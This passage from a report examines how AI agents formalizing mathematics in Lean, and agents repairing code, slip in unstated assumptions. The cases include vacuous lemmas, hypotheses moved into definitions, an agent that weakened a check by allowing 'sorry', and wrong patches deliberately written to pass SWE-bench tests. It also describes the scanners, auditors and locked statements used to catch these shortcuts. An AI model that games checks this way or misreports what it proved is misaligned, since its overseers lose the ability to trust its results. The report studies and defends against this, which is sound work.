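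The first Lean version required projectors whose sum stayed within a certain bound, but it didn't require them to be close to A_a or even to act on the same space. On 9 April, an agent satisfied it with the 1×1 matrix [1], on a one-dimensional space unrelated to the problem. This matrix is a projector because 1² = 1, so Lean accepted the proof. The agent hadn't added a hypothesis, but it had left out the part of the conclusion that later stages needed. Any agent building on the lemma would have had to prove the closeness separately or assume it.

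An automated reviewer noted the risk before the change went in, but its comment could not block the merge. A tracked issue followed 19 minutes afterwards, and the agents corrected the statement that night. The proof took until May. It treats three cases, according to a number ζ that measures how far the original is from projective:

- For ζ = 0, it projects onto the part of the space that A_a leaves unchanged.
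- For ζ between 0 and ¼, it applies a cutoff to the eigenvalues, sending each to 0 or 1.
- For ζ above ¼, the permitted error 2√ζ exceeds 1, and matrices of zeros are close enough.

### An operator defined as its own formula

A later stage needs to know how much a quantity can vary between neighbouring points. Suppose there are M points, and let W(u, v) be the probability of picking u at random and then moving to v by redrawing one coordinate. For a function f on the points, the variation across such moves is

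½ Σ W(u, v) (f(u) − f(v))².

The paper equates this sum over edges with a matrix expression, M⁻¹I − K, where K is the matrix with entries W(u, v). The identity takes a short calculation. Expanding the square gives

½ Σ W(u, v) f(u)² + ½ Σ W(u, v) f(v)² − Σ W(u, v) f(u) f(v).

The move is equally likely in either direction, and each point comes up with probability 1/M, so the first two terms add up to (1/M) Σ f(u)². The last term comes from K. Together, these terms are the matrix expression applied to f.

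In March an agent skipped the calculation by defining the edge-sum operator to be M⁻¹I − K and then proving the two equal with `rfl`, Lean's command for things that are equal by definition. This put the assumption inside the definition, where searching for `sorry` or listing the hypotheses would not reveal it. Twenty-nine days later, automated reviewers removed the lemma's completion mark and called it a "vacuous tautology". The later stage had to connect the matrix to differences between actual points, which the definition did not contain. On 1 May agents defined the operator as the edge sum and proved the identity.

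### A lemma that assumed what it should build

The self-improvement lemma keeps errors from accumulating over the induction. It takes a polynomial measurement G that roughly agrees with the provers' answers and builds a better one, H, whose error depends only on the parameters of the test. On 9 April an agent wrote a version that relied on a "bridge package" of four assumptions, one of which was that H had the required properties. The proof did not use the condition that G agrees with the answers. An issue about the package did not appear until 31 days later.

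Agents restored the intended statement on 11 May, but one part of the proof still depended on a false assumption. The construction solves an optimization problem. For each polynomial g, a matrix A_g records how well g fits the provers' answers. The task is to choose matrices T_g with no negative eigenvalues, whose sum is at most the identity I, so that Σ Tr(T_g A_g) is as large as possible. A companion problem asks for the matrix Z with the smallest trace such that Z ≥ A_g for every g. (For matrices, X ≥ Y means that X − Y has no negative eigenvalues.)

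The proof needs a solution whose T_g add up to exactly I. At the optimum,

(I − Σ T_g) Z = 0.

On 6 May an agent assumed that Z ≥ I, because Z would then be invertible, the first factor would have to be zero, and the proof could continue. The assumption is false in general. Suppose there is one polynomial and the matrices are ordinary numbers, with A = ½. The smallest Z that is at least ½ is ½, which is less than 1. No later agent could therefore have proved the assumption for all provers.

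The eventual repair needs no assumption about Z. Let S = I − Σ T_g be whatever is missing from the sum. Adding S to any one of the T_g makes the sum equal I. Because S and A_g have no negative eigenvalues, this cannot lower the quantity being maximized, which was already at its maximum, so the new choice is also optimal. This argument, together with a proof that the two optimization problems have the same optimum, closed the gap on 19 May.

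### Two scanners and their blind spots

The team wrote scripts to catch patterns that recurred. The proof-debt scanner searches declarations linked to the paper for names that agents tended to give to unproved steps, such as `Bridge`, `Package`, `Residual` and `Assumptions`. A second script looks for hypotheses that repeat the conclusion, by comparing the significant words in each. In one April version of the induction theorem, a hypothesis contained all 11 of the conclusion's significant words.

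Lu and colleagues later ran the final version of the proof-debt scanner on 23 older snapshots of the code. It flagged 63 declarations in the snapshot from 6 May. The scanner went into service on 11 May. At first it only gave warnings, but by that night code had to pass it to be merged, and the number of flagged declarations fell to zero the same day. It was still zero in the last snapshot, from 5 June.

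Agents did not prove 63 missing steps in a day. The proof of the optimization argument, for example, came eight days later. An agent can satisfy the scanner by restoring a statement and marking its gap with `sorry`, or by choosing a more innocent-sounding name. The team evidently worried about renaming, because it warns agents in its audit prompt that mechanically changing names solves nothing.

The second scanner found matches in only one of the 23 snapshots, and agents had already removed that hypothesis by the time the scanner was put into use. Between May and mid-July, the blocking checks ran 4,113 times and failed 49 times. Timeouts and similar faults caused 42 of the failures. Markers that labelled a blueprint entry as unfaithful caused six, the proof-debt scanner caused one, and the scanner for repeated conclusions caused none. Lu and colleagues say that reviewers and proving sessions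 caught most defects earlier. The scanners may also have discouraged agents from trying the shortcut, but nobody ran the project without them for comparison.

Neither scanner would have caught the 1×1 matrix or the operator defined as its own formula, because those shortcuts involve no suspicious name or extra hypothesis. The scanners would also have missed a function the agents used when pasting slices together. When a slice yielded no polynomial, the function substituted the zero polynomial. Everything compiled, but the pasted polynomial had the wrong values on those slices.

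An assumption can also be hidden in a data structure that bundles a matrix with an unproved claim about it. The team's rule was to merge a new structure only if it came with a theorem that constructs it, a theorem that uses it, or an issue describing what remained to be proved.

Reviewers had to find the rest by reading. The team collected 21,651 review comments and reports, most of them from automated reviewers, and classified 55.2% as concerning mathematics and agreement with the paper. One was about a lemma on average agreement over random questions. In the draft, the "random" question was always the same one, so provers who failed on almost every other question still satisfied the lemma.

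The 55.2% figure is rough. A language model summarized each entry, and a script then sorted the summaries by keyword. Breaking ties the other way lowers the share to 45.2%. In a separate trial on the comments that opened a review thread, language models put 37.2% in this category, compared with the script's 57.0%.

Reviewers can also favor anything that compiles, as the proving agents do. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a similar system, uses an agent that cannot edit files to search for "a valid but wrong theorem", because an agent that designs, proves and judges its own work cannot reliably notice its own drift. FormalFlow loads its review instructions from a protected copy so that an agent cannot soften the rules for its own submission. On 20 May, an agent repairing a failed check weakened the check by adding `sorry` to its list of allowed axioms. An audit caught the edit 14 minutes later, before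 it reached the main code.

### Conditions missing from the published proof

Sometimes the agents were right that the theorem needed another condition. As printed, the paper's theorem requires k ≥ md, where k controls how many slices the proof samples. This allows k = 0 when d = 0. The theorem's error bound contains the factor k², so with k = 0 the permitted error is zero and the theorem guarantees perfect agreement.

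That promise is false. If the permitted failure rate is 100%, any strategy passes, including one where the provers answer 0 at one point and 1 at another. A polynomial of degree 0 is constant, so it cannot match both answers. The formal theorem therefore requires 0 < k. An agent that quietly added this hypothesis would have produced the correct theorem, but readers of the paper would not have learned that the printed one was wrong.

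The formalization also replaced k ≥ md with k ≥ 400md. The pasting stage uses a standard probability bound that requires k ≥ 2d/θ. Since θ = 1/(200m), this means k ≥ 400md. Lu and colleagues attribute the printed condition to a typographical error. This correction is based on what the proof requires, so it's a weaker finding than the counterexample at k = 0.

To separate such corrections from shortcuts, the team introduced gap notes on 29 April. An agent that suspected an error in the paper had to file a note instead of changing the Lean statement on its own. The note had to include the paper's claim, the step that failed, a proposed correction and the consequences for later results. It also had to give a counterexample or reduce the problem to a small claim that someone could refute. A human then decided whether to correct the paper's statement, repair the Lean code or close the note. Until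 then, every affected declaration linked to the note.

The agents and reviewers filed 25 notes. Nine were closed because an audit found no discrepancy, thirteen led to repairs of the formalization, and three led to corrected theorem statements. In most cases the paper's statement didn't need to change, so an agent allowed to add a condition whenever it got stuck would usually have weakened the theorem unnecessarily.

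Two of the repairs show how tempting the extra condition can be. The published induction uses the inequality

(1 + 1/(100m)) (m² + 3) ≤ (m + 1)²

and justifies it "because m ≥ 2". But the induction starts at m = 1, where the left side is 4.04 and the right side is 4. The human authors had made an added assumption of their own. Requiring m ≥ 2 in Lean would have made the step compile and broken the induction. The agents instead proved a tighter bound on the pasting error, which brings the left side down to 2.42 at m = 1. Similarly, the pasting argument failed for d = 0, and the agents wrote a separate proof for that case instead of excluding it.

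A failed search for a proof is weak evidence that a condition is missing, since the proof may just be hard. *CompCert4Lean* (2026), which describes how agents moved a verified C compiler into Lean, gives an example of stronger evidence. One theorem had lost its assumptions about number formats in translation. The agents constructed a counterexample, which Lean checked, before anyone changed the theorem's statement.

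FormalFlow had one of the original paper's authors available to audit the statements and judge the gaps, an advantage few projects can count on. Thomas Vidick, another author of the 2020 paper, has since completed a formal proof of MIP\* = RE on top of the library, and Vidick would have had to prove any assumption still hidden in the library's main theorem.

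## Comparing the proved statement with the requested one

FormalFlow's supervisors could ask one of the paper's authors whether a Lean statement matched the published one. Most projects have only the published text, so someone has to compare the formal statement with it and account for each difference. Lean's kernel can't do this because it checks only the Lean file.

### Tying every hypothesis to a page

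*Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a dedicated agent makes this comparison. The system wrote a Lean library of about 80,700 lines, built around five theorems from Aad van der Vaart's textbook *Asymptotic Statistics*, which studies how estimates behave as the amount of data grows. Added assumptions are easy to miss in this field because standard textbooks attach slightly different technical conditions to the same theorem, and a condition that an agent invented can look like one borrowed from another book.

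The paper names two ways in which an agent can hide a step it cannot prove. In hypothesis laundering, the agent turns the step into an extra hypothesis of the main theorem, as Ilin's agents did 42 times. In definition drift, it puts the condition into a definition that the theorem uses. The even-number theorem from the start of this report shows the difference:

```
structure Num where
  val : ℕ
  even_val : Even val

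theorem relocated (x : Num) : Even (x.val * x.val + x.val) :=
  (x.even_val.mul_left x.val).add x.even_val
```

Constructing a `Num` requires a proof that its value is even, so the theorem covers exactly the same cases as the version with the hypothesis `h`, even though it has no hypothesis about evenness.

The auditing agent keeps a table with a row for each hypothesis of a main theorem and each field of a definition. Every row gets one of four labels:

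- `high-confidence`: the condition appears in the book, and the row quotes it with a page number.
- `lean-artifact`: Lean needs the condition to express what the book means. The row must name the specific need, and "implicit in book" is not an acceptable reason by itself.
- `implied`: a sentence in the book presupposes the condition. For example, a distribution that "has a covariance matrix" must have finite second moments.
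- `potential-drift`: the book offers no support.

By default, the system treats a `potential-drift` row as a mistake in the proof plan and sends the work back. It refers the question to the human user only if a counterexample or repeated failure suggests that the theorem needs the condition.

### Four conditions that a better plan removed

One of the five theorems, the local asymptotic minimax bound, limits how good any estimator can be. An estimator's error typically shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so statisticians multiply the error by √n and measure how bad the result is with a loss function ℓ. By the theorem, the largest average loss over parameter values near the true one is, in the limit, at least the average loss of a normally distributed error with a certain covariance.

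The loss must be bowl-shaped, meaning that ℓ(−x) = ℓ(x) and that, for every c, the set of errors x with ℓ(x) ≤ c is convex.

An early plan went straight to average loss under a normal distribution of parameter values, which mixed up two stages of the argument. When the agents later got stuck, they added conditions instead of questioning the plan. Candidate versions of the theorem came to require that the loss be continuous and grow without bound, that a certain average risk be bounded, and that the function being estimated be measurable. The result compiled with no `sorry` and only the standard axioms.

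The conditions on the loss exclude useful cases. Take

ℓ(x) = 0 if |x| ≤ 1, and ℓ(x) = 1 otherwise.

The average loss is then the probability that the rescaled error exceeds 1, which a statistician may well want to know. The loss itself is bowl-shaped, but it jumps at |x| = 1 and never rises above 1. Wei and colleagues use a simpler counterexample to the growth condition, a loss that is always zero.

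The auditor labelled all four conditions `potential-drift`, so the planning agent had to find another proof. The new proof follows the book more closely and needs none of the conditions.

Two other conditions remained in the proved statement. The loss must be lower semicontinuous, which lets it jump as long as it takes the lower value at the jump, and the rescaled errors must not drift off to infinity. The theorem in the book allows any bowl-shaped loss and any sequence of estimators, but its proof begins by imposing these two restrictions. The auditor accepted them as `high-confidence` because they are in the book. That is reasonable, but a user who asked for the theorem as printed would get a narrower one and should be told.

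### The same conditions, moved into definitions

The semi-parametric convolution theorem covers models with infinitely many unknowns, such as those with an unknown curve. In the limit, the rescaled error of any suitably regular estimator behaves like a normally distributed error with a fixed covariance, plus independent noise, so no such estimator can do better than the normal part alone.

The agents tried to derive this from a version of the theorem for finitely many unknowns, but their derivation needed a stronger kind of differentiability than the book assumes. The book requires the quantity of interest to be differentiable along each path of distributions through the true one, and the approximation error may shrink at a different rate on each path. The derivation needed a single rate for all paths. For example, suppose the error on path k at distance t is min(1, kt). On any one path the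 error shrinks to zero as t does, but however small t is, some path still has an error of 1.

This uniform rate became a hypothesis of the main theorem, along with a regularity condition on the directions the paths may take. A third unsupported condition, which appeared only in an intermediate version, required the user to supply a family of paths that the book constructs in its proof.

After the auditor rejected all three, a later attempt moved the two hypotheses into definitions, adding a field called `hadamard_remainder` to the definition of differentiability and one called `bounded_dense` to the definition of the set of directions. The theorem's own list of hypotheses then showed no added assumptions, and the `potential-drift` column was briefly empty. The auditor compared the new fields with the book's definitions and found no basis for either. The agents removed them in one commit and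 eventually rewrote the proof using a construction from one of the book's examples, which made all three conditions unnecessary.

Some extra fields belong in a definition. The book calls a model differentiable in quadratic mean if the integral of a certain squared error shrinks fast enough. In Lean, the integral of a function that cannot be integrated is 0 by convention, so a model could pass this test just because its squared error cannot be integrated. The extra field in the Lean definition excludes such models, which restores the book's meaning.

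Every agent, including the auditor, ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so the auditor may miss the same errors as the agents it checks. Wei and colleagues do not measure how often its labels are wrong. A table of conditions can also miss a restriction in scope. For example, the released convolution theorem covers only the case where the set of directions is a linear space, while the book's statement also covers convex cones. The paper discloses this restriction, but the final table has no `potential-drift` row for it.

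### Compilation, axiom lists and locked statements

Much of the comparison needs judgment, but software can narrow down what a person has to read.

If the file compiles, the proof establishes the theorem stated in the file. Lean accepts `relocated` and would accept it no matter how misleading the name `Num` was.

Checking the axiom list can rule out placeholders and invented axioms, but the list doesn't show a theorem's hypotheses or the conditions inside definitions. It can also change when the theorem hasn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* tests the 26 Lean files behind one website's claims of machine-checked results. For a one-line example, Lean 4.35.0 lists two axioms, while Lean 4.36.0 adds a third, `Classical.choice`, because the new release finds a different proof of a routine fact. Six checkers accepted all 26 files, yet thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond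 what the files proved. The site's owner found them by comparing the text with the code.

A locked statement gives stronger protection. Lean's package index, Reservoir, describes a tool called Comparator, which takes one file with the requested theorem and another with the agent's solution. For the even-number example, the settings might be:

```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
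  "theorem_names": ["requested"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"]
}
```

An agent that adds `(h : Even n)` to the theorem now fails, because its statement differs from the one in the challenge file. An ordinary Lean check does not compare the premises of the two statements.

The lock must also cover definitions, or an agent could change what the statement means without editing it. Wei and colleagues save a snapshot of each main theorem together with the project's definitions behind it. The snapshot is under a thousand lines, whereas expanding every detail would take around 100,000, too many for a person to review. A script rejects any commit that changes the snapshot but not the auditor's table. The script can detect that a definition changed, but someone still has to decide whether the new version is faithful.

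Locking works best when the statement was written by people with no stake in the proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Claude had helped to produce. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and has no readable paper. Torres (2026) recounts in *No. 035* that the Lean community certified the next day that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it. Mathlib already contained the statement, so nobody had to read the 17 million lines to know what they proved.

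Other theorems need far more new definitions. In his Xena post, Buzzard discusses the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code contain the definitions the statement depends on, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the formal statement is correct. That makes sense for a theorem of this kind, because a wrong definition of one group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. A proof is much weaker evidence when an error could make the theorem easier to prove, as an added hypothesis does.

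### When the checker itself is wrong

All these checks assume a sound kernel, but on 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a kernel bug. It was made with AI help and contained no `sorry`. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar published the disproof knowingly, so this was not a case of an agent passing off unfinished work.

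Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The Lean developers released a fix within about an hour, according to their account, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Running a second checker would not have helped here, since Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that Nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the file.

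Kumar's file had the right statement but an invalid proof, so fixing the kernel bug was enough to make Lean reject it. No kernel fix would make Lean reject `returned`, because its proof is valid.

Better checkers are still worth having. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes building one that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. The community then used this checker on the Riemann hypothesis proof. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. But agents did add hypotheses without being asked in Ilin's project, in FormalFlow and in the statistics library.

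### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, two companies published Lean proofs that differed from their papers in ways that readers could find and check. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cn).

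On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted it. Both papers give an algorithm that takes time

2^O(n · log log n / √log n).

Anthropic's Lean proof covers this bound. OpenAI's covers a slower one:

2^O(n · (log log n)² / √log n).

Either bound refutes ETH, because its exponent divided by n tends to zero and eventually falls below any c. The difference between the bounds is larger than it looks from the formulas. The table shows the exponent divided by n, using base-2 logarithms and setting the unknown constant in the O to 1 for illustration.

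| Number of switches n | OpenAI's paper | OpenAI's Lean theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | 1 | 4 |
| 2^256 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2^65,536 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 2^(2^32) | 0.0005 | 0.016 |

Under this simplification, the paper's bound falls below 2ⁿ once n passes 65,536, while the Lean bound does so only once n passes 2^65,536. ETH is a claim about the limit, so the Lean proof fully answers whether it is false. A user who wants to cite the faster running time has to rely on the paper.

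OpenAI disclosed the difference in the document accompanying its Lean code, writing that the manuscript gives "the sharper time bound". *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, also mentioned it two days after the announcement.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports what Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed about who compared the formal statements with the papers. Anthropic's paper describes the Lean proof as "written by AI models and reviewed by other instances of the same models", and says AI models also made the comparison. Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that a reader could check it. OpenAI did not name anyone who made the comparison. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the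 papers.

The Lean proofs also measure time differently from the papers. Both proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, whereas the papers state running times for a model of an ordinary computer. This rarely matters for a result like ETH, because one standard machine can simulate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. A time of T becomes at most about T^k for some fixed k. If T = 2^f(n), then T^k = 2^(k·f(n)), and the O in the exponent absorbs the factor k. But the Lean files omit this step.

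Carlos Toledo, an independent replicator whose tools are written with Claude, pointed out the missing step on the day of the announcements. On 6 November Toledo reported checks that supply it for both companies' proofs, along with a machine-checked time bound for the ordinary-computer model. Toledo's records note that some connecting steps are still in prose, that the checks use modified copies of the companies' files, and that Claude agents wrote the connecting proofs. Toledo also calls the match between ETH as defined in Lean and ETH in the textbooks "a reading, not a theorem", because nobody has formally proved that they are the same claim.

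The refutation does not depend on that reading. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler versions of the proof by 28 October, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a further simplification a month later. People can read those arguments without trusting any Lean definitions.

Other files in OpenAI's October release cover much less than the papers they accompany. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only one of its corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper can easily assume that it does.

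A Lean proof can also differ from the paper's proof of the same theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) find in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. If the formal statement is right, the theorem stands, but Lean has not checked the written argument. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical English is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. That result covers all possible texts, so it does not determine how well a careful reader or a model can do on a particular theorem.

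### A task that was easier than intended

Sometimes the agent proves exactly what it was given, and the mistake is in the task. This happened with problem 124 in Thomas Bloom's online catalogue of Paul Erdős's problems. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran the Aristotle prover on a formal version of the problem. Aristotle solved it, and people were soon sharing the result as the solution to a problem that had been open for decades.

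The problem starts with different whole numbers d₁, …, d_r, all at least 3, such that

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(d_r − 1) ≥ 1.

For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once.

The short proof depends on counting 1 as a power, which the formal version allowed because d⁰ = 1. For any power x greater than 1, the smaller powers of a base d have the sum 1 + d + d² + …, which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these sums over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because of the condition on the bases. So if the smaller powers can make every number up to their total, there is no gap before x, and including x extends the range. Repeating this reaches every number.

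Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked a harder question in a 1996 paper, in which the powers of each base d start at d or higher instead of at 1. Leaving out the 1s lowers each base's total by 1, so with three bases the argument can fall short by 3 at every stage, and the short proof no longer works. The harder version also requires that the bases have no common factor, because if they were all even, for instance, every sum would be even. Erdős later posed the question in a looser form that allowed the easier reading.

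Comparator would have accepted Aristotle's solution, since its statement matched the one in the task. Aristotle had no extra condition to disclose. Only a reader who knew the history of the problem could tell that the proof left the harder question open.

Rute (2025) raised this risk on the Lean community's chat server a month later, arguing for challenge files that give each open problem a standard formal statement. Rute warned that the statement itself could be wrong and said its writers should make this clear. One precaution is to review the statement before any agent starts proving it. *Turing Agent* uses a separate agent to compare the main theorem and any new definitions with the source text, then keeps them unchanged while other agents write the proof. This prevents later changes to the statement, but any error the review misses also remains.

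### How often formal statements match

A model that translates English into Lean can make its task easier by changing the meaning. This problem is called "formalization gaming", and Wei and colleagues cite Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut's *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) on it. The available rates mostly measure whether translations are faithful, without separating deliberate shortcuts from misunderstandings.

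When agents translate statements into code, the code compiles much more often than it matches the intended meaning. On ShadowBench, a set of 178 research-level statements, the best agent's translations compiled 61.8% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 11.2% of the time. *Turing Agent* did better on 143 problems in theoretical computer science, where nearly all its statements compiled and 57–62% matched the intended meaning.

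Because a translation also fails if it drops a condition, weakens the conclusion or misreads a definition, none of these figures measures how often premises are added. To find added premises, a reviewer has to go through the Lean statement and look for each of its conditions in the English. A reviewer who only checks that each condition in the English appears in Lean will approve `returned`, which contains everything in the request plus an extra hypothesis.

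ShadowBench tests a translation by breaking the reference claim into several smaller statements. The translation passes only if it implies all of them and they together imply it. A translation with an added hypothesis normally fails the first condition, because a theorem about even numbers doesn't imply a claim about odd ones.

An automated test of whether the two statements are equivalent must limit how much new mathematics the prover can do. Any statement logically implies a theorem that has a proof, because the prover can prove the theorem from scratch without using that statement. But if the limit is too strict, the test may reject two statements that are equivalent.

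Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, use the comparison in training as well as in testing. Their definition of a correct translation works in both directions, "neither adding assumptions nor dropping conditions". They reward a model on a graded scale:

| What the model produces | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lean code that does not compile | 0.05 |
| A complete proof of the wrong statement | 0.30 |
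| The right statement with an unfinished proof | 0.50 |
| The right statement with a complete proof | above 0.90 |

Many earlier systems rewarded any proof that Lean accepted, so a complete proof of the wrong theorem earned full marks. Under this scale, a model that gets stuck scores higher by leaving a visible gap than by changing the theorem.

When the system had four attempts at each problem, this training and a redesigned set of tools around the model raised the share of correct translations from 15.7% to 36.7%. As an add-on to Claude Code, AIProver raised that agent's share from 41.9% to 79.8%, which still left about one problem in five wrong. Both comparisons change several things at once, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the reward.

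## Code repairs that work only under unstated conditions

Ordinary software rarely has a formal statement that Lean could check. When an agent repairs a program, the specification is usually a few paragraphs of English and the grader is a set of tests.

### Grading a patch

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from real projects on GitHub. The agent receives an issue report, which describes a bug or a missing feature, and a copy of the code from before the developers addressed it. It returns a patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the problem is gone. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after that fix, and they show whether the patch broke something else.

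By the standard in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the tests of a valid task accept any solution that does what the instruction asks and reject all the rest. Even a tiny task can fall short of that. Suppose a program contains this function:

```python
def average(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

The issue report reads: "`average([])` crashes with a division by zero. Please fix." The agent submits this patch:

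```python
def average(values):
    if not values:
        return 0
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

The grader runs two tests:

```python
def test_ordinary_list():      # pass-to-pass
    assert average([2, 4]) == 3

def test_empty_list():         # fail-to-pass
    average([])                # must not crash
```

Both pass, but the patch assumes no caller needs to tell "no data" from a true average of zero. A greenhouse program, for example, might turn on the heating when the average temperature over the last hour is 0 °C or lower. If the sensor fails in July, the list is empty, the average comes out as 0, and the heating starts. Before the patch, the program would have crashed, and somebody would probably have noticed.

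One more test exposes the assumption:

```python
def test_no_data_is_not_zero():
    assert average([]) != average([-1, 1])
```

The patch returns 0 for an empty list, so it fails when callers must tell missing data from a true zero, such as the average of −1 and 1. A patch that returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", passes. The issue report could also have stated the requirement: "For an empty list, return `None`, so that callers can tell missing data from zero." If the report had asked for 0 instead, the original patch would be correct and contain no added assumption.

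The condition is about the rest of the program, so someone who reads only `average` and its tests is unlikely to spot it. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes the same problem with rules that experts know but nobody has written into the code. It recommends saving each counterexample with the rule it exposed, because an expected output doesn't show why one passing repair is acceptable and another isn't.

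### How often accepted patches are wrong

The problem is older than language models. Early repair tools such as GenProg generated many variants of a faulty program and used the tests to pick one. Researchers came to call a patch "plausible" if it passed the tests, and "correct" only if the program then did what it was meant to do. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of such tools in which plausible but incorrect candidates outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. The wrong patches typically deleted functionality, according to *RoboBugBench* (2026). Such a patch can pass as long as no test uses the deleted feature.

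*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) states that 28.5% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers selected, accept an incorrect patch. The figure comes from *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), which made a narrower claim that Rajan has since corrected.

Rajan tested 49 tasks from two of the benchmark's twelve projects, the web framework Django and the astronomy library Astropy. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote deliberately wrong patches, and Rajan ran the projects' own tests on them. The model could study the logs of its failed attempts and try again in two more rounds. At least one wrong patch passed the tests on 14 tasks.

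Rajan later ran the passing patches and the developers' fix on the same inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, every passing patch turned out to be correct, which left 11 tasks, or 22.4%. The rate drops to 8.2% if a patch counts as wrong only when it misbehaves on an input stated in the issue report. Such a patch has plainly not done the task. A patch that differs from the developers' fix only on other inputs may rest on an added assumption, but it may also be a legitimate alternative.

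With a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate rose to 57.8% when the model could see 30 lines of the developers' fix and to 32.0% when it couldn't. All of these rates describe what passes the tests when a model is trying to fool them, not how often agents submit wrong patches while trying to do the job.

Other audits start from patches that agents submitted in the normal way:

- Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected passing patches from the 30 top agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They wrote tests for code that the original tests never reached. Then they had a model invent plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to reject those too.
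- *SWE-Proof* (2026) searched for inputs on which Claude Opus 4.8's patches and the developers' fixes behave differently.
- Rajan examined the five highest-scoring models with downloadable patches on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with hand-written tests. A patch counted as wrong only if it differed from the reference solution on a stated requirement and three separate model reviews called it wrong.

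| Audit | Passing patches | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| *SWE-Proof* | 425 | 31.5% |
| Rajan, on DeepSWE | 1,344 | 0.9% |

The rule for calling a patch wrong probably explains much of the spread in reported error rates. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the 1,344 patches differed from the reference on some stated requirement. Two model reviewers both called 47 of them wrong. A stricter review then confirmed 12 as wrong, judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan also mentions TestJack, an audit that used different models and a different rule, which rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs.

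So 0.9% is a lower bound, and the benchmark's tests do accept some incomplete patches. *Veritas* (2026) removed one piece from the reference patch for each of 106 DeepSWE tasks, and 36 of the resulting patches still received full scores.

The higher rates may instead be too high, because stronger tests can reject good patches. When Rajan had a model write extra tests, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result failed on the developers' own fix. One of them checked that a function decoded HTML characters, when its job is to encode them. Yu and colleagues tried to avoid this by loosening any new test that required details specific to the developers' version.

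### Which wrong patches rest on an added assumption

None of these audits counts added assumptions separately, but the test from the first section helps sort their examples. The test is to identify the condition under which a patch would be correct, then check whether that condition could hold for the user.

Yu and colleagues describe a case from Django. The task was to make Django pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, so the developers' fix converts the password with `str()`. Twenty-five agent patches left out the conversion and still passed, because the only password in the test was the string `'secret'`. They fail if the password is configured as a number. A maintainer might accept that condition, since most passwords are strings, but would first have to know about it.

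The other examples in the table come from Rajan.

| Passing patch | Source | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the password unconverted | Leaderboard agents | Every password is a string |
| Gives wrong samples from skewed distributions | Leaderboard agent | The distribution isn't skewed |
| Keeps the index needed for decoding in memory | Deliberate attack | The same running program encodes and decodes |
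| Looks up answers in a list of the 16 tested queries | Deliberate attack | Nobody ever sends another query |
| Returns unshuffled items where the issue asks for a random sample | Ordinary agent run | Never, since it fails on the issue's own example |

The first three patches depend on added assumptions, each true for some users. The list of 16 queries also depends on a condition, but that condition rules out nearly every use of the program, so the patch is a way of cheating the tests. The last patch is simply wrong.

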